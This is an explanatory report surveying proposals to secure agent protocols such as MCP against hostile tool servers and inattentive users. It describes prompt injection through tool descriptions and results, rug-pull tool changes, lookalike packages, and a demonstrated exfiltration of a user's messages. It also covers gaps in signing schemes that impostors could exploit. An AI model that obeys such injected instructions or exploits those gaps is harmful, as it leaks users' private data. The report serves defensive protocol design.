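# Proposals to redesign agent protocols for untrusted servers and inattentive users

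## What agent protocols assume about servers and users

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it do things such as read files, query databases or send mail. Developers used to build a separate connector for every pairing of a model with a service. An agent protocol replaces those connectors with one common format, so any application that supports the format can use any tool written for it. The main such protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes it as the de facto standard and adds that its spread has outpaced the development of its security model. Because anyone can write a tool, agents often depend on tools from strangers. Security researchers have proposed many ways to make that safe even when the stranger is hostile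 and the user is not paying attention.

### Hosts, servers and two messages

The *host* is the application a person uses, such as a chat client or a code editor. It runs the language model, keeps the conversation and applies any permission rules. A *server* is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or someone else's. The host creates a separate *client* for each server, a component that talks only to that server. Users and hosts find servers in a *registry*, a public catalogue to which developers submit them.

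Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, states that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full history and controls anything that passes between servers. This separation applies to the connections, however, and the model on the host's side can still copy data from one server's result into a call to another, as Mikelionis points out in *What Is an MCP Server?*, a guide from the vendor Decodo.

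Suppose an office worker has an agent that can read the company's payroll files, send email through a mail server, and extract text from images through a third-party server. She asks it to read an invoice and email the total to the accountant.

The client mainly uses two messages, `tools/list` and `tools/call`. It sends `tools/list` to request the tools that a server offers. The recognition server replies with a *tool definition* for each, which contains a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. Here there might be a single tool that takes an image and returns the words in it. The host adds the definition to the text that the model reads. When the model selects the tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, in this case the invoice image. The server runs its code and returns a result, normally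 text, which the host also adds to what the model reads. The model finds the total there and selects the mail server's sending tool, and the client sends another `tools/call` with the accountant's address and the total.

The server that offers a tool supplies everything the model reads about it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also lets a server's list of tools change over time and does not require a server's name for itself to be unique, so if two servers each offer a tool named `search`, the host has to tell them apart.

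The current revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, will be replaced by one planned for 30 March 2027. It removed sessions, so every request now stands alone, but a hostile server can still keep what it receives. The release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a server that needs to carry state between calls issue an identifier, which the model passes back with the next call. The state stays in the server's storage, where the host cannot see it.

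A second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to other agents. Google created it, and SerpApi's *The State of MCP*, a vendor's review of early 2026, lists it under the same foundation as MCP. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, treats the two as complementary, with MCP running tools and A2A among the standards that coordinate work above it. An agent reached through A2A may also be a stranger's program, so many of the same difficulties arise.

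### What encryption and login settle

Two older standards already protect remote connections. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind web addresses that begin with https, lets the client verify that it has reached the server entitled to the name in the address, and stops anyone in between from reading or altering the traffic. OAuth, a standard for delegated login, lets a person authorise one application to act on her account at another service without giving that application her password. She logs in to the service, which issues a token with certain permissions, and the application presents the token with its requests. In the example, the mail server could use OAuth to confirm that the agent acts for this worker and may send mail in her name.

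TLS authenticates an address and OAuth authorises a user, but neither tells the host whether to trust the recognition server with the invoice. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) argues that the host needs to know whether it may use a server as a source of tools at all, since "a valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate." His company distributes an extension designed to close this gap. A name that was once trustworthy can also become unsafe. The vendor Ox Security examined 5,095 hostnames behind servers in three public registries and found that over 2% no longer resolved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Some were for sale, and a buyer could get a genuine certificate for such a name and receive calls that users meant for the previous owner.

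The messages also have no field for the sensitivity of data, so a host cannot learn from the protocol that a server may see invoices but not salaries. The server writes its own list of tools, and the typical host passes the whole list to the model, so admitting a server means admitting every tool it advertises, now and after any later change. Metere noticed this when he wanted his own agent to use Google's mail server. He writes that the obvious setup would give the model every tool on offer, perhaps including one that deletes every message. He does not call any of this a bug. MCP's designers left these matters outside its scope, and he thinks its minimalism explains its rapid adoption.

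Even the older protections are partial. Authorization in MCP is optional, as the NSA stresses, and many implementations omit it. A server on the user's own machine usually communicates with the host through a local pipe, which does not use TLS, and its code may run with the same privileges as the host. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run." The maintainers' development kit does not defend against this, and anyone who wants to isolate such a server has to arrange that separately.

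### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and the consent prompt

A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable marker separating them. *Prompt injection* is text in data or tool output that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. Gaire and colleagues name documents, emails and tool outputs as carriers. Tool definitions can carry it too, because the model reads the description of every tool the host shows it, even those it never calls. A hostile server can therefore send the model instructions before any of the server's tools are used.

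Injection does damage by exploiting the agent's permissions. Computer security has an older term, *confused deputy*, for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate rights for the outsider's ends. The worker's agent can read payroll files and send mail. A remote recognition server can do neither, but if the model follows instructions in the text the server returns, the agent does both for the server. In Metere's description, nothing intervenes between the model's decision and the network write.

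The MCP maintainers also use the term for a narrower fault in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, where a server accepts a login token issued for another service and forwards it, so that the next service wrongly assumes someone has checked it. The maintainers forbid this forwarding, and a server can refuse tokens not meant for it. These rules do not stop an agent from misusing a token it properly holds.

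For protection, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) relies mainly on the *consent prompt*, a dialog that asks the user to approve an action before it runs. Under MCP's rules for tools, a human "should" always be able to deny a call, and the application "should" show the inputs first, to prevent data leaks. In standards language, "should" marks a recommendation that implementers may set aside for good reason, while "must" is binding. According to MCP's general overview, hosts "must" obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." Consent therefore depends on each host's developers. Gaire and colleagues report from the research they surveyed that human approval is the primary defence against the risks of agents and often the only one.

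### The two presumptions

The maintainers do not claim that servers are honest, and several of their documents warn that some may not be. The design's assumptions are the conditions that must be true for it to protect anyone.

Agent protocols largely assume that servers are honest, meaning that they describe their tools accurately, return data free of hidden instructions, and use what they receive only for the current call. Many of the rules bind the party that might be hostile. For instance, Model Context Protocol requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but an attacker will ignore this requirement. Clients must also treat a server's annotations (optional notes on how a tool behaves) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That rule is sound, but it leaves each host to work out which servers to trust.

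The design also assumes that **users read what they approve**. The Model Context Protocol overview requires users to understand and consent to all data access and operations. How people actually answer such dialogs is a matter for experiment, but even careful reading would leave two problems. The NSA notes that an approved server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without a new request, so the user's approval may no longer match what the server does. An approval can also be too broad. In a test reported by Infosecurity Magazine, Ox Security gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a single "always-allow" permission for a harmless file, and a malicious server then obtained a sensitive file with no further prompt. Anthropic replied that this was the documented behaviour. Ox used an old model, Haiku 3.5, but the missing prompt resulted from the scope of the permission,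 which a better model would not narrow.

A draft Model Context Protocol extension for transferring files, published in November 2026, has the host ask the user for approval before it sends a file. When no user is present, the host falls back on "agent policy", and the draft leaves whoever runs the agent to decide what that policy should contain.

The redesign proposals drop the assumptions that servers are trustworthy and that users pay attention. Their designers want to know what protection remains when an attacker wrote the server and the user approves everything or is away.

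### The invoice, with a hostile server

Return to the office worker, and let the recognition server be hostile. It has two ways to do harm.

The recognition server may work through the model by adding instructions to the invoice text it returns, directing the agent to open the payroll files and include their contents in the mail or in the next call to the server. If the model follows these instructions, each step is a well-formed message from an authorised client, encrypted with TLS, and the mail server's token is valid. The worker may see a consent prompt for sending mail, which she asked the agent to do.

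A malicious server can also steal data through its own code, without deceiving the model. It reads the invoice correctly, returns the correct total and keeps a copy. The next call, perhaps for a harmless public document, gives it a reason to contact the internet, and it sends the copy out as well. The messages between host and server are the same as in honest use, so a filter on the model's input cannot detect the theft. If the server runs without restrictions on the worker's own machine, it may not need to wait for a call, because it can open the payroll files directly.

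These two routes need different defences, and a control that closes one may leave the other open. The NSA describes a demonstration of the first, in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also had a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's messages without notice or approval. To hide the attempt, the server showed a harmless description at installation and changed it later.

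MCP's growth in 2026 has multiplied the connections open to this kind of abuse. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly downloads of the kits developers use to build clients and servers, four times the figure at the start of the year. By late November the total had passed 700 million, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (2026), which relays Anthropic's own count. Downloads overstate the number of people involved, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Actual use has risen steeply too. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, though this ratio doesn't show the absolute volume. Ox Security's study covered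 15,465 servers, and Soria Parra and Delimarsky's *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026) counts more than 2,500 contributors to the protocol project.

People who accept that servers may be hostile and users inattentive still disagree about where protection belongs. Some would keep the protocol small and leave security to hosts, operating systems and the companies that deploy agents. Others want publishers to sign their servers, or third parties to scan and certify them before anyone connects. Some would sandbox each server's code, whatever its author intended, and others would isolate servers from one another as a browser isolates websites. Information-flow control labels data by source or sensitivity and blocks it from reaching places not cleared for that label. Capability systems replace an agent's broad standing rights with unforgeable references, each granting access to one resource.

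## The case for keeping security out of the protocol

MCP's maintainers want it to stay small. They think a protocol should define the messages between host and server, and leave stopping dangerous actions to software that can see and block them. That software may be the host, the operating system, or a *gateway*, a proxy that a company places between its agents and the servers they call.

### Why the maintainers resist additions

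A protocol becomes more useful as more programs adopt it, so the maintainers try to make it easy to adopt. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture description, servers "should be extremely easy to build" and the host handles the complicated work. Any security requirement in the core protocol would apply to every server developer, including one whose server only reports the weather.

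The Core Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol cite its design principles when they accept or reject proposals, and those principles explain their reluctance to add to the protocol. Removing a feature from a widely used protocol is nearly impossible, so "'no' today leaves the door open while 'yes' closes it forever." The maintainers also prefer a "good enough" design to a correct one that is harder to implement. This argument can also be applied to security. If strict rules drove developers back to custom connectors, hosts and gateways would lose the common format that lets them apply the same controls to many tools.

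The maintainers also avoid adding permanent structure to compensate for weaknesses that better models may not have. On that view, a field designed to protect today's models from injected instructions is not worth adding if later models will resist them. The principle covers only part of the problem, because a hostile recognition server can keep a copy of every invoice however good the model is.

### What a message format can check

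The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification leaves enforcement of its consent rules to implementers because those rules apply to things that never appear in a message. For tools, MCP "does not mandate any specific user interaction model", so a host may show a dialog, a list or nothing. Adding a field to record the user's approval would not help much, because the host would fill it in and the server could not verify it.

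The host has the same difficulty with servers. Each server should send its name and version with every result, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes these as "self-reported by the sender" and advises implementers not to rely on them for security decisions. The message format also does not show what a server's code does with an invoice after reading it.

The protocol can enforce a rule when a breach is visible in the message itself. If a request lacks a required field, the server must reject it, and an honest server can do so without anyone's cooperation. The maintainers have since adopted a similar standard for proposals to change the specification, which cannot become final until the project's conformance suite, the tests that score official development kits, includes a matching scenario. Writing a scenario for a missing field is far easier than writing one for whether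 a user understood a dialog.

### Risk depends on the deployment

A tool that is harmless in one setup can be dangerous in another, depending on which other tools the agent has. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of a tool that searches email in a March 2026 post on tool annotations. They use the term "lethal trifecta", coined by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three has everything an attacker needs to steal data. The office worker's agent has them through the payroll files, the invoice text and the mail server.

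Researchers demonstrated the problem by chaining a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a local tool that runs code. No server in such a chain needs information about the others. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the maintainers treat risk as a property of the whole session, and only the host has access to all of it.

Operators also want different things. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has more reason to trust them than someone who installs a stranger's. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation dialogs as friction and rely on sandboxes, while enterprises want more information about each tool. A single compulsory rule would probably suit one of these groups badly.

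### Tool annotations

The core does include one small vocabulary for risk. Since the March 2025 revision, a server can attach four optional true-or-false hints to a tool. A host assumes a cautious value for any hint the server omits.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog if true |
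| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy things, not only add them | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | true | Examine the output for untrusted content |

A host that follows these defaults treats an undescribed tool as able to destroy data and reach the outside world, so a server gains nothing by omitting the hints. It can gain by setting them falsely, since a server that sets `readOnlyHint` to true can still delete files. This is the reason for the rule against relying on annotations from untrusted servers.

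During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable." Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

In their March 2026 post, the maintainers claim a modest role for hints. Hints from a trusted server can determine which calls need confirmation. They can also feed a *policy engine*, software that applies rules such as "block open-world tools in sessions that have accessed private data", provided it checks them against other signals. Hosts had made little use of hints by then. According to the maintainers, no client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in approval prompts. The closest feature in production was GitHub's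 read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had enabled.

The same post acknowledges that a hint does not help the model resist an injected instruction and cannot stop a tool from sending data out, which the maintainers consider a job for network controls or sandboxing. It adds that a hint on one tool gives no information about the rest of the session.

Five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open at the time, including trust and sensitivity labels from GitHub and OpenAI. The maintainers ask whether each proposal is "a hint or a contract". If its value depends on the annotation being true, they want it in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. By this test, most security guarantees do not belong in annotations, because they are worthless if a hostile server can falsify them.

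### What changed on 28 July 2026

The maintainers did make some security rules compulsory in the revision of 28 July 2026. Several of the most important concern login and address a weakness in how one client deals with many servers.

In OAuth, an *authorization server* logs the user in and gives the client a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for a token. Each MCP server may rely on a different authorization server, and a hostile one can try to trick the client into sending it a code that an honest one issued. The revision counters this with the `iss` field, which names the issuer of a response. According to Model Context Protocol's changelog, authorization servers "should" include the field, and clients "must" compare any value they receive with the issuer on record before they redeem the code. Clients can still accept a response without the field, but in their account of the release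 candidate, the maintainers say they expect a future version to reject it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Clients must also store their credentials under the identifier of the authorization server that issued them, and never present them to another. If an MCP server moves to a new authorization server, the client has to register again. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) stresses that none of this introduces a new concept, since companies that run OAuth have long handled the same problems. These rules help keep the office worker's mail credentials away from a hostile login service, but they don't protect the invoice, which the agent is authorized to send to the recognition server.

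Each remote request must now also carry its method and the tool's name in two HTTP headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, and servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match. A gateway can therefore allow or refuse a call without reading the body. The worker's employer could allow the mail server's tool for sending messages and block the one for deleting them. Agentic AI Foundation describes developers connecting a dozen servers to their coding agents before platform teams could ask a question, and argues that those teams can now govern MCP as they govern the rest of their infrastructure.

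This control has two gaps. The server chooses the tool name that the gateway sees, so a tool named `search` may do something else. The headers also belong to the HTTP transport, so they are absent when a host connects to a local server through a pipe.

The maintainers also deprecated *sampling*, which lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. New servers that need a model should call a model provider directly, and existing uses will keep working for at least twelve months. Servers may now request input from the user only while processing a call from the client, so every such request traces back to something the user or the agent started. This prevents some unprompted requests from hostile servers, but a tool result can still contain instructions for the model.

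### Extensions

The revision's formal *extension* mechanism lets developers build security features outside the core. Each extension has its own maintainers, version numbers, and an identifier based on a reversed domain name, such as `io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks`. The client and server each declare the extensions they support, and an extension works only if both have declared it. Official extensions include Tasks, for long-running work, and MCP Apps, which lets servers supply interfaces that the host displays in a sandboxed frame.

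Companies want audit trails and company-wide login, but Model Context Protocol's roadmap of March 2026 shows that its maintainers expected most of that work to become extensions because enterprise needs "shouldn't make the base protocol heavier for everyone else." Under the protocol's rules, each extension is off until a developer enables it, and the maintainers of each development kit choose which extensions to support.

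Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents, objects that this puts an unstable layer on top of a stable core. The Core Maintainers approve an extension's first version but need not review later ones, so its authors could ship a breaking change every day. The extension rules limit this somewhat, since breaking changes should be rare once an extension reaches beta, and stable extensions follow the core's revisions. Arcade also complains that no client has to support any extension, which is true.

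If an extension required servers to prove who published them, a hostile server could avoid the requirement by not declaring support for the extension. The extension would protect the user only if the host chose to refuse every server that lacked it.

### The roadmap

In August 2026 the maintainers published new priorities, and Model Context Protocol's announcement lists five:

- messaging for long-running agents
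- a single HTTP-based transport for local and remote servers
- agent identity and enterprise security
- improvements to tools and other basic features
- better development kits

After its 16 November update, the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap still did not list signed tool definitions, server isolation or labels that follow data among its deliverables.

MCP's login rules assume a person at a browser, but the caller may now be an agent working for someone who is away. As part of their security priority, the maintainers want a standard way for servers to recognise such agents and to give a sub-agent less authority than its parent. They also plan to finish DPoP, which ties a token to a key the client holds, so that a thief who copies the token cannot use it. Most of this protects servers from impostors and users from stolen tokens. It offers little protection against a connected server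 that turns out to be hostile. The transport work might help indirectly, since running local servers over HTTP instead of a pipe could give them the headers that gateways read.

Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group does cover the missing subjects, including server identity, signed assertions, trust roots and the treatment of tools that change after approval. It vets ideas and passes them to the groups that own the relevant part of the protocol. It names *interceptors*, components that examine traffic as it passes, as the main place to enforce security decisions while an agent runs. Proposals outside the five priorities can still succeed, but they wait longer for review and must meet a higher standard.

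The March 2027 revision is unlikely to do much to change this. The maintainers postponed it from December 2026, and its review window closes in mid-January. The first changes on Model Context Protocol's list are adopting a newer version of a login standard and restoring an optional field that the July revision dropped by mistake. The roadmap allows for unlisted work, so a late addition is still possible.

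### Optional duties that nobody performs

The main objection is that developers skip what they don't have to do. By the maintainers' own account, many servers ship without annotations, clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. According to the November roadmap, most implementers have not adopted a separate set of labels that mark the intended audience and priority of content, and those labels may be deprecated.

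Security vendors see a similar problem with the July revision. Maxim Zavodchik, who directs threat research at Akamai, told SecurityWeek that critical boundaries are "now entirely dependent on how developers implement them." In Akamai's example, clients now pass identifiers and stored state back to servers, and a server that accepts them without checking may act on forged data. Akamai sells security products, and the victim in its example is the server, but security again depends on each developer's care.

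The maintainers reply that making annotations optional made it easier for authors to write servers, and that some of the open proposals aim to fill the gaps. The group working on these proposals includes Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, which build both hosts and servers and so have reasons to write annotations and to act on them. The maintainers tell client developers to keep "actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls", meaning software that blocks an action regardless of what the model outputs or the server reports.

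This answer is good for hostile servers, since changing "should" to "must" would not make an attacker comply. It is weaker for hosts, whose developers are mostly honest and could follow a binding rule. The specification could require every host to ask before it runs a tool that has no annotations, and a test could check whether it does. But a host running an unattended agent has nobody to ask, so it would have to block the tool or apply some other rule.

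## Signing and attesting tool servers

To sign a document, a publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key, such as a host, can then confirm without contacting anyone else that the holder of the private key signed that exact document. Changing a single character makes the check fail. A hostile publisher can sign its own documents too, so the host also needs a *trust root*, the set of keys whose signatures it accepts. An *attestation* is a signed statement about a server. It may come from the server's publisher, a third party or the hardware the server runs on.

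The proposals differ mainly in what they sign.

| Signed object | Usual signer | What a valid signature proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's identity | An authority that checked it | The key belongs to that publisher or address | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Package bytes | The publisher or its build system | The download is what the publisher released | What the code does |
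| Tool definition | The publisher | The name, description and schema are the publisher's own | Whether the tool does what its description claims |
| Each message | Whoever sent it | The message came from the key's holder, unaltered | Whether its contents are safe |
| Statement about a server | A third party | The third party made that statement | Whether it is still true |
| Measurement of running code | The hardware | A particular program was running at that moment | Whether the program is harmless |

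### Packages

Sigstore and TUF are working systems that predate MCP and protect software of every kind. With Sigstore, developers don't have to guard a long-lived key. A developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a new key to that account. The developer's software signs the package, records the signature in a public log and discards the key. Anyone who downloads the package can check that it was signed while the certificate was valid. The account's owner can also search the log for signatures they did not make.

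The Update Framework (TUF) protects the distribution of packages. An old, vulnerable version still has a valid signature, so an attacker who controls a download site could keep offering it. TUF gives several keys different roles. One signs the list of packages and their *hashes* (short fingerprints computed from the bytes), and another signs a short-lived statement identifying the newest list. A root set of keys, normally kept offline, can replace the others, and TUF can require several keyholders to sign together.

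MCP does not require hosts to check either kind of signature. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% told users to run code straight from a GitHub address with no integrity check. The most common way they identified for malicious servers to reach users was through package names almost identical to trusted ones. Signing alone doesn't stop this, because an attacker can properly sign the lookalike package.

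A package signature also covers only code that the user downloads. If the recognition server runs on its owner's machines, the office worker never receives the package and cannot tell what the owner is running. Hardware can help. Archestra's catalogue entry for *attestable-mcp-server* describes a server inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it is running. The server sends this certificate while setting up the encrypted connection, and anyone can build the published code and compare the result with the certificate. Somebody still has to read that code to find out whether it keeps copies of invoices.

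### Tool definitions

Signed definitions are meant to stop two attacks. A hostile server may copy the name and description of a trusted tool, or it may behave well until the user approves it and then change (a *rug pull*). *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that publishers sign each tool's whole definition, including a version number and the permissions the tool needs. Any change to the definition would require a new version and signature.

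When a client receives a tool definition, it verifies the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if verification fails. It then looks for a version that the user approved earlier. If the tool is new or the version is newer, the client asks the user for approval. If the version is older, the client issues a warning and then follows its own policy. If the version number is the same, the client compares the hash of the contents with the stored one. If the hashes differ, the definition changed without a new version number, and the client logs this as tampering.

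In the published procedure, however, the client then asks the user whether to approve the altered tool anyway. Most of ETDI's protection against rug pulls therefore depends on the user's answer, and a user who approves everything gets little from it.

The signed definition can also include a hash of the server's *API contract*, a formal description of the requests that its backend accepts. This catches some backend changes, but code can change while the contract stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a wallpaper tool that keeps its version number and starts uploading financial documents. The tool could do this without any change to its signed definition.

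In a second variant, an OAuth identity provider issues a token that names the tool, its version and its permissions. Clients then need to trust a few identity providers instead of storing a key for every publisher. ETDI is a research proposal with prototype code in a modified copy of MCP's Python development kit.

The published A2A specification has a similar feature. Each agent has an *agent card*, a document that lists its name, address, skills and login requirements. The card's publisher can optionally attach one or more signatures, and a client that checks them can detect a card that someone else altered or forged. The signatures cover the card, not the work that the agent later returns.

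### MCPS

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) combines identity, message and definition signatures in one layer on top of MCP. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. Sharif submitted the first version as an individual in March 2026, and by May the IETF had not assigned it to any publication stream. He revised it in August.

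Each client and server has an *agent passport*, a credential that ties a public key to a name and an *origin*, meaning the scheme, host and port of a web address. A *trust authority*, which any organisation can run, signs the passport. The client must reject a passport whose origin differs from the address it connected to, so an attacker can't present another server's passport from his own address.

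Every message then carries a signed envelope. The sender hashes the message, adds the time, the passport's identifier and a *nonce* (a random number used once), and signs the combination. The recipient rejects any message that repeats a nonce or is more than five minutes old, allowing one minute for inaccurate clocks, so someone who records a signed request to send mail cannot submit it again. The recipient then checks the passport, its origin and its level before verifying the signature. Both sides must also encode the data identically before signing or verifying it, because JavaScript and Python can produce different bytes for the same number. Sharif uses an existing standard that fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers.

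Publishers can sign their tool definitions as well. The client stores the hash of each definition at first use and compares it on every later connection. In the March version, the signature covers the name, description, input schema and author's origin. Sharif stresses the description because attackers put their instructions there. The signature omits the optional hints described earlier, so a publisher could apparently change `readOnlyHint` from false to true without changing the hash.

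MCPS has five levels, which determine how much a host checks.

| Level | Passport | Other requirements | Default response to a changed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Self-signed or none | None | None specified |
| L1 | Signed by any trust authority | Signed messages | Ask the user |
| L2 | Signed by an authority in the trust root | Signed messages | Ask the user |
| L3 | As L2, and the authority has confirmed control of the address | Signed tool definitions | Reject |
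| L4 | As L3, and the authority has audited the server's security | Both sides authenticate, with live revocation checks | Reject |

L1 may not exist in practice, because another rule in the draft treats a passport as L0 if its chain of signatures does not lead to a key in the trust root. That includes passports from every authority the host does not already recognise.

A larger problem is that the two sides exchange passports and agree on a level during MCP's opening `initialize` exchange. Siddique (2026) explains in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that the July revision removed that exchange and moved its contents into each request. The August version of Sharif's draft still relies on `initialize`. Each envelope carries only a passport's identifier, so the draft needs another way to deliver the passport itself, which can be as large as 8,192 bytes.

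The draft also tries to prevent *downgrade attacks*, in which someone between the client and server tampers with the negotiation to weaken security. After negotiating, each side signs a hash of the exchange as it saw it, and the connection ends if the hashes differ. This detects changes to the terms. But if the attacker removes every mention of MCPS, neither side sends or expects a signed hash. Operators can guard against this by configuring the client to require a level above L0, so that it disconnects.

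### The invoice under MCPS

Suppose the recognition company has an L3 passport and the worker's host refuses anything lower. A trust authority has confirmed that the company controls its address, and the company has signed the definition of its tool. On first contact, the host checks the passport, address and signature, then stores the definition's hash and shows the definition to the model.

An impostor at a lookalike address can't pass as the company, because the origin in a copied passport won't match the address and the host treats a passport the impostor signs as L0. An intruder who takes over the company's server without its private keys can't alter the definition or sign results. If the company itself adds instructions to the description to steer the model, the signature is still valid but the hash no longer matches, and by default the host rejects the tool without asking the worker.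 The host also rejects honest updates this way, so someone has to review them or the tool stops working.

One kind of impersonation may still succeed. Ox Security found that some hostnames behind public servers are for sale. A buyer of the company's old hostname would control the address, so a trust authority could issue him a genuine L3 passport. He could then copy the old definition word for word and sign it with his new key. The hash would stay the same because, in the March version, it covers the author's address but not the author's key. The passport, signature and hash would therefore all pass the host's checks. Storing the publisher's key with the hash would fix this, but would also raise an alarm whenever an honest publisher changed keys.

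MCPS does not stop the two thefts described at the start. A hostile server can sign a result that contains instructions for the model, and a valid signature does not show whether the server kept a copy of the invoice. A description that contained hostile instructions from the first day becomes the stored version. Sharif acknowledges this limit and tells implementers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. The signed result does show which key signed the instructions, which could help an investigator after the theft.

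### Attested admission

Metere starts from the host's side. His document, the *clearance assertion*, records that an approved signer has cleared a server for data up to a certain sensitivity. The default scale runs from public and internal to confidential and beyond, and a hospital or government department can substitute its own. The server publishes the assertion at a fixed address, and the host fetches it before any tool call. For each key in the trust root, the host also stores the levels that the key may approve. It then makes the following checks in order and stops at the first failure:

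1. The document is well formed and describes an MCP server.
2. It names a signing key and carries a signature.
3. The named key is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root allows that key to approve servers at the stated level.
6. The signature matches the document.
7. The stated level is at least as high as the task requires.
8. If the document lists permitted hosts, the server is at one of them.

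Quick checks of form come first, followed by checks of the signer's authority, the signature, and finally whether the clearance is high enough for the task. The last check prevents a signer approved only for internal data from clearing a server for confidential data, even with a valid signature.

The eighth check matters because anyone can download the assertion, so an impostor could publish a copy at his own address. If the assertion has no list of hosts, the copy passes every check. Metere's adversarial tests exposed this weakness in an earlier version, and he now recommends the list but keeps it optional. When the list is missing, he relies on mutual TLS, in which both ends present certificates.

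The host keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each admitted server and refuses any other call before it sends anything over the network. It also repeats the clearance check at each call. Metere's list for Google's mail server includes reading labels, searching messages and creating drafts, so an injected instruction to delete every message fails even if the server advertises a tool for it. The list contains only tool names, so a hostile server can still change what a permitted tool does. Metere leaves detecting changed definitions to a separate monitoring program.

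The mechanism ships in both editions of his company's software, Enclawed. The stricter edition refuses servers that fail, and the open edition warns and lets the host decide. Google publishes no clearance assertion, so the connection to its server relies on a configuration file that Enclawed signs. In this case, which inspired the design, the list of tools provides the protection, and no third party attests to anything about Google's server.

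Metere has also written the design as a formal specification for MCP. He lists submitting it to the maintainers as future work, although his acknowledgements cite a companion proposal, number 2809, in the MCP project's repository. He argues that the design should be standardised because an assertion means little if only one vendor's hosts can read it. His point about interoperability is reasonable, but even with a common format, hosts would still have to decide which signers to trust.

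### Certificates for protocol features

Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension that limits what a server may do within the protocol. MCP servers declare their own "capabilities", which here means protocol features such as offering tools or data, not the unforgeable references that security researchers call capabilities. The client cannot independently check these declarations. Under AttestMCP, an authority signs a *capability certificate* that lists the features a server may use. The host can then refuse a server that offers only data but tries to send prompts to the model through sampling, a feature the July revision has since deprecated.

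Each message also carries a timestamp, a nonce and an HMAC, which is a code computed with a secret key that both ends hold. The client rejects messages more than 30 seconds old. The HMAC shows the recipient that the message came from the other end, but unlike a signature it can't prove this to an outsider, because the recipient could have produced the same code.

AttestMCP also asks the user before sending data from one server to another. Maloyan and Namiot measured a reduction in successful attacks, but they assumed that users read these requests carefully. When an older server has no certificate, the host can warn the user, ask for permission or refuse to connect. The client remembers which servers have presented a valid certificate and warns if one later connects without it. This addresses the downgrade that MCPS can miss, but it doesn't help on first contact with a malicious server that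 never claimed to support AttestMCP. AttestMCP is a research proposal, which Maloyan and Namiot tested as an add-on to the client.

### Leases tied to running code

A server's code can change after every earlier check has passed. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to update a ticket. Before the agent's call arrives, the provider's system reverts to an older, vulnerable version of the program. The login token is still valid, so OAuth does not detect the change.

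One proposal is a *lease*, a short-lived permission for one limited call to one expected program. The host first sets the limits, including the tool, the object it may act on, the range of arguments and any other services the tool may contact. A verifier then examines evidence about the program that will handle the call and signs a result with an expiry time. A lease issuer combines this result with the user's login and the host's limits, and ties the lease to the client's key.

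A gate in front of the tool checks the login token, the lease, the client's proof that it holds the right key, and the age of the verifier's result. It also rejects forbidden reuse of the lease and any call outside the limits. The tool runs only if all these checks pass. As a formula, the condition is:

Allow ⇒ OAuthOK ∧ FreshWorkload ∧ WithinBounds

*Workload* here means the particular running program. Low-risk reads can skip the lease if both the host and the provider allow it. High-risk calls need fresher evidence and may need a single-use lease. If the risk is uncertain, the host can only move the call to a stricter class.

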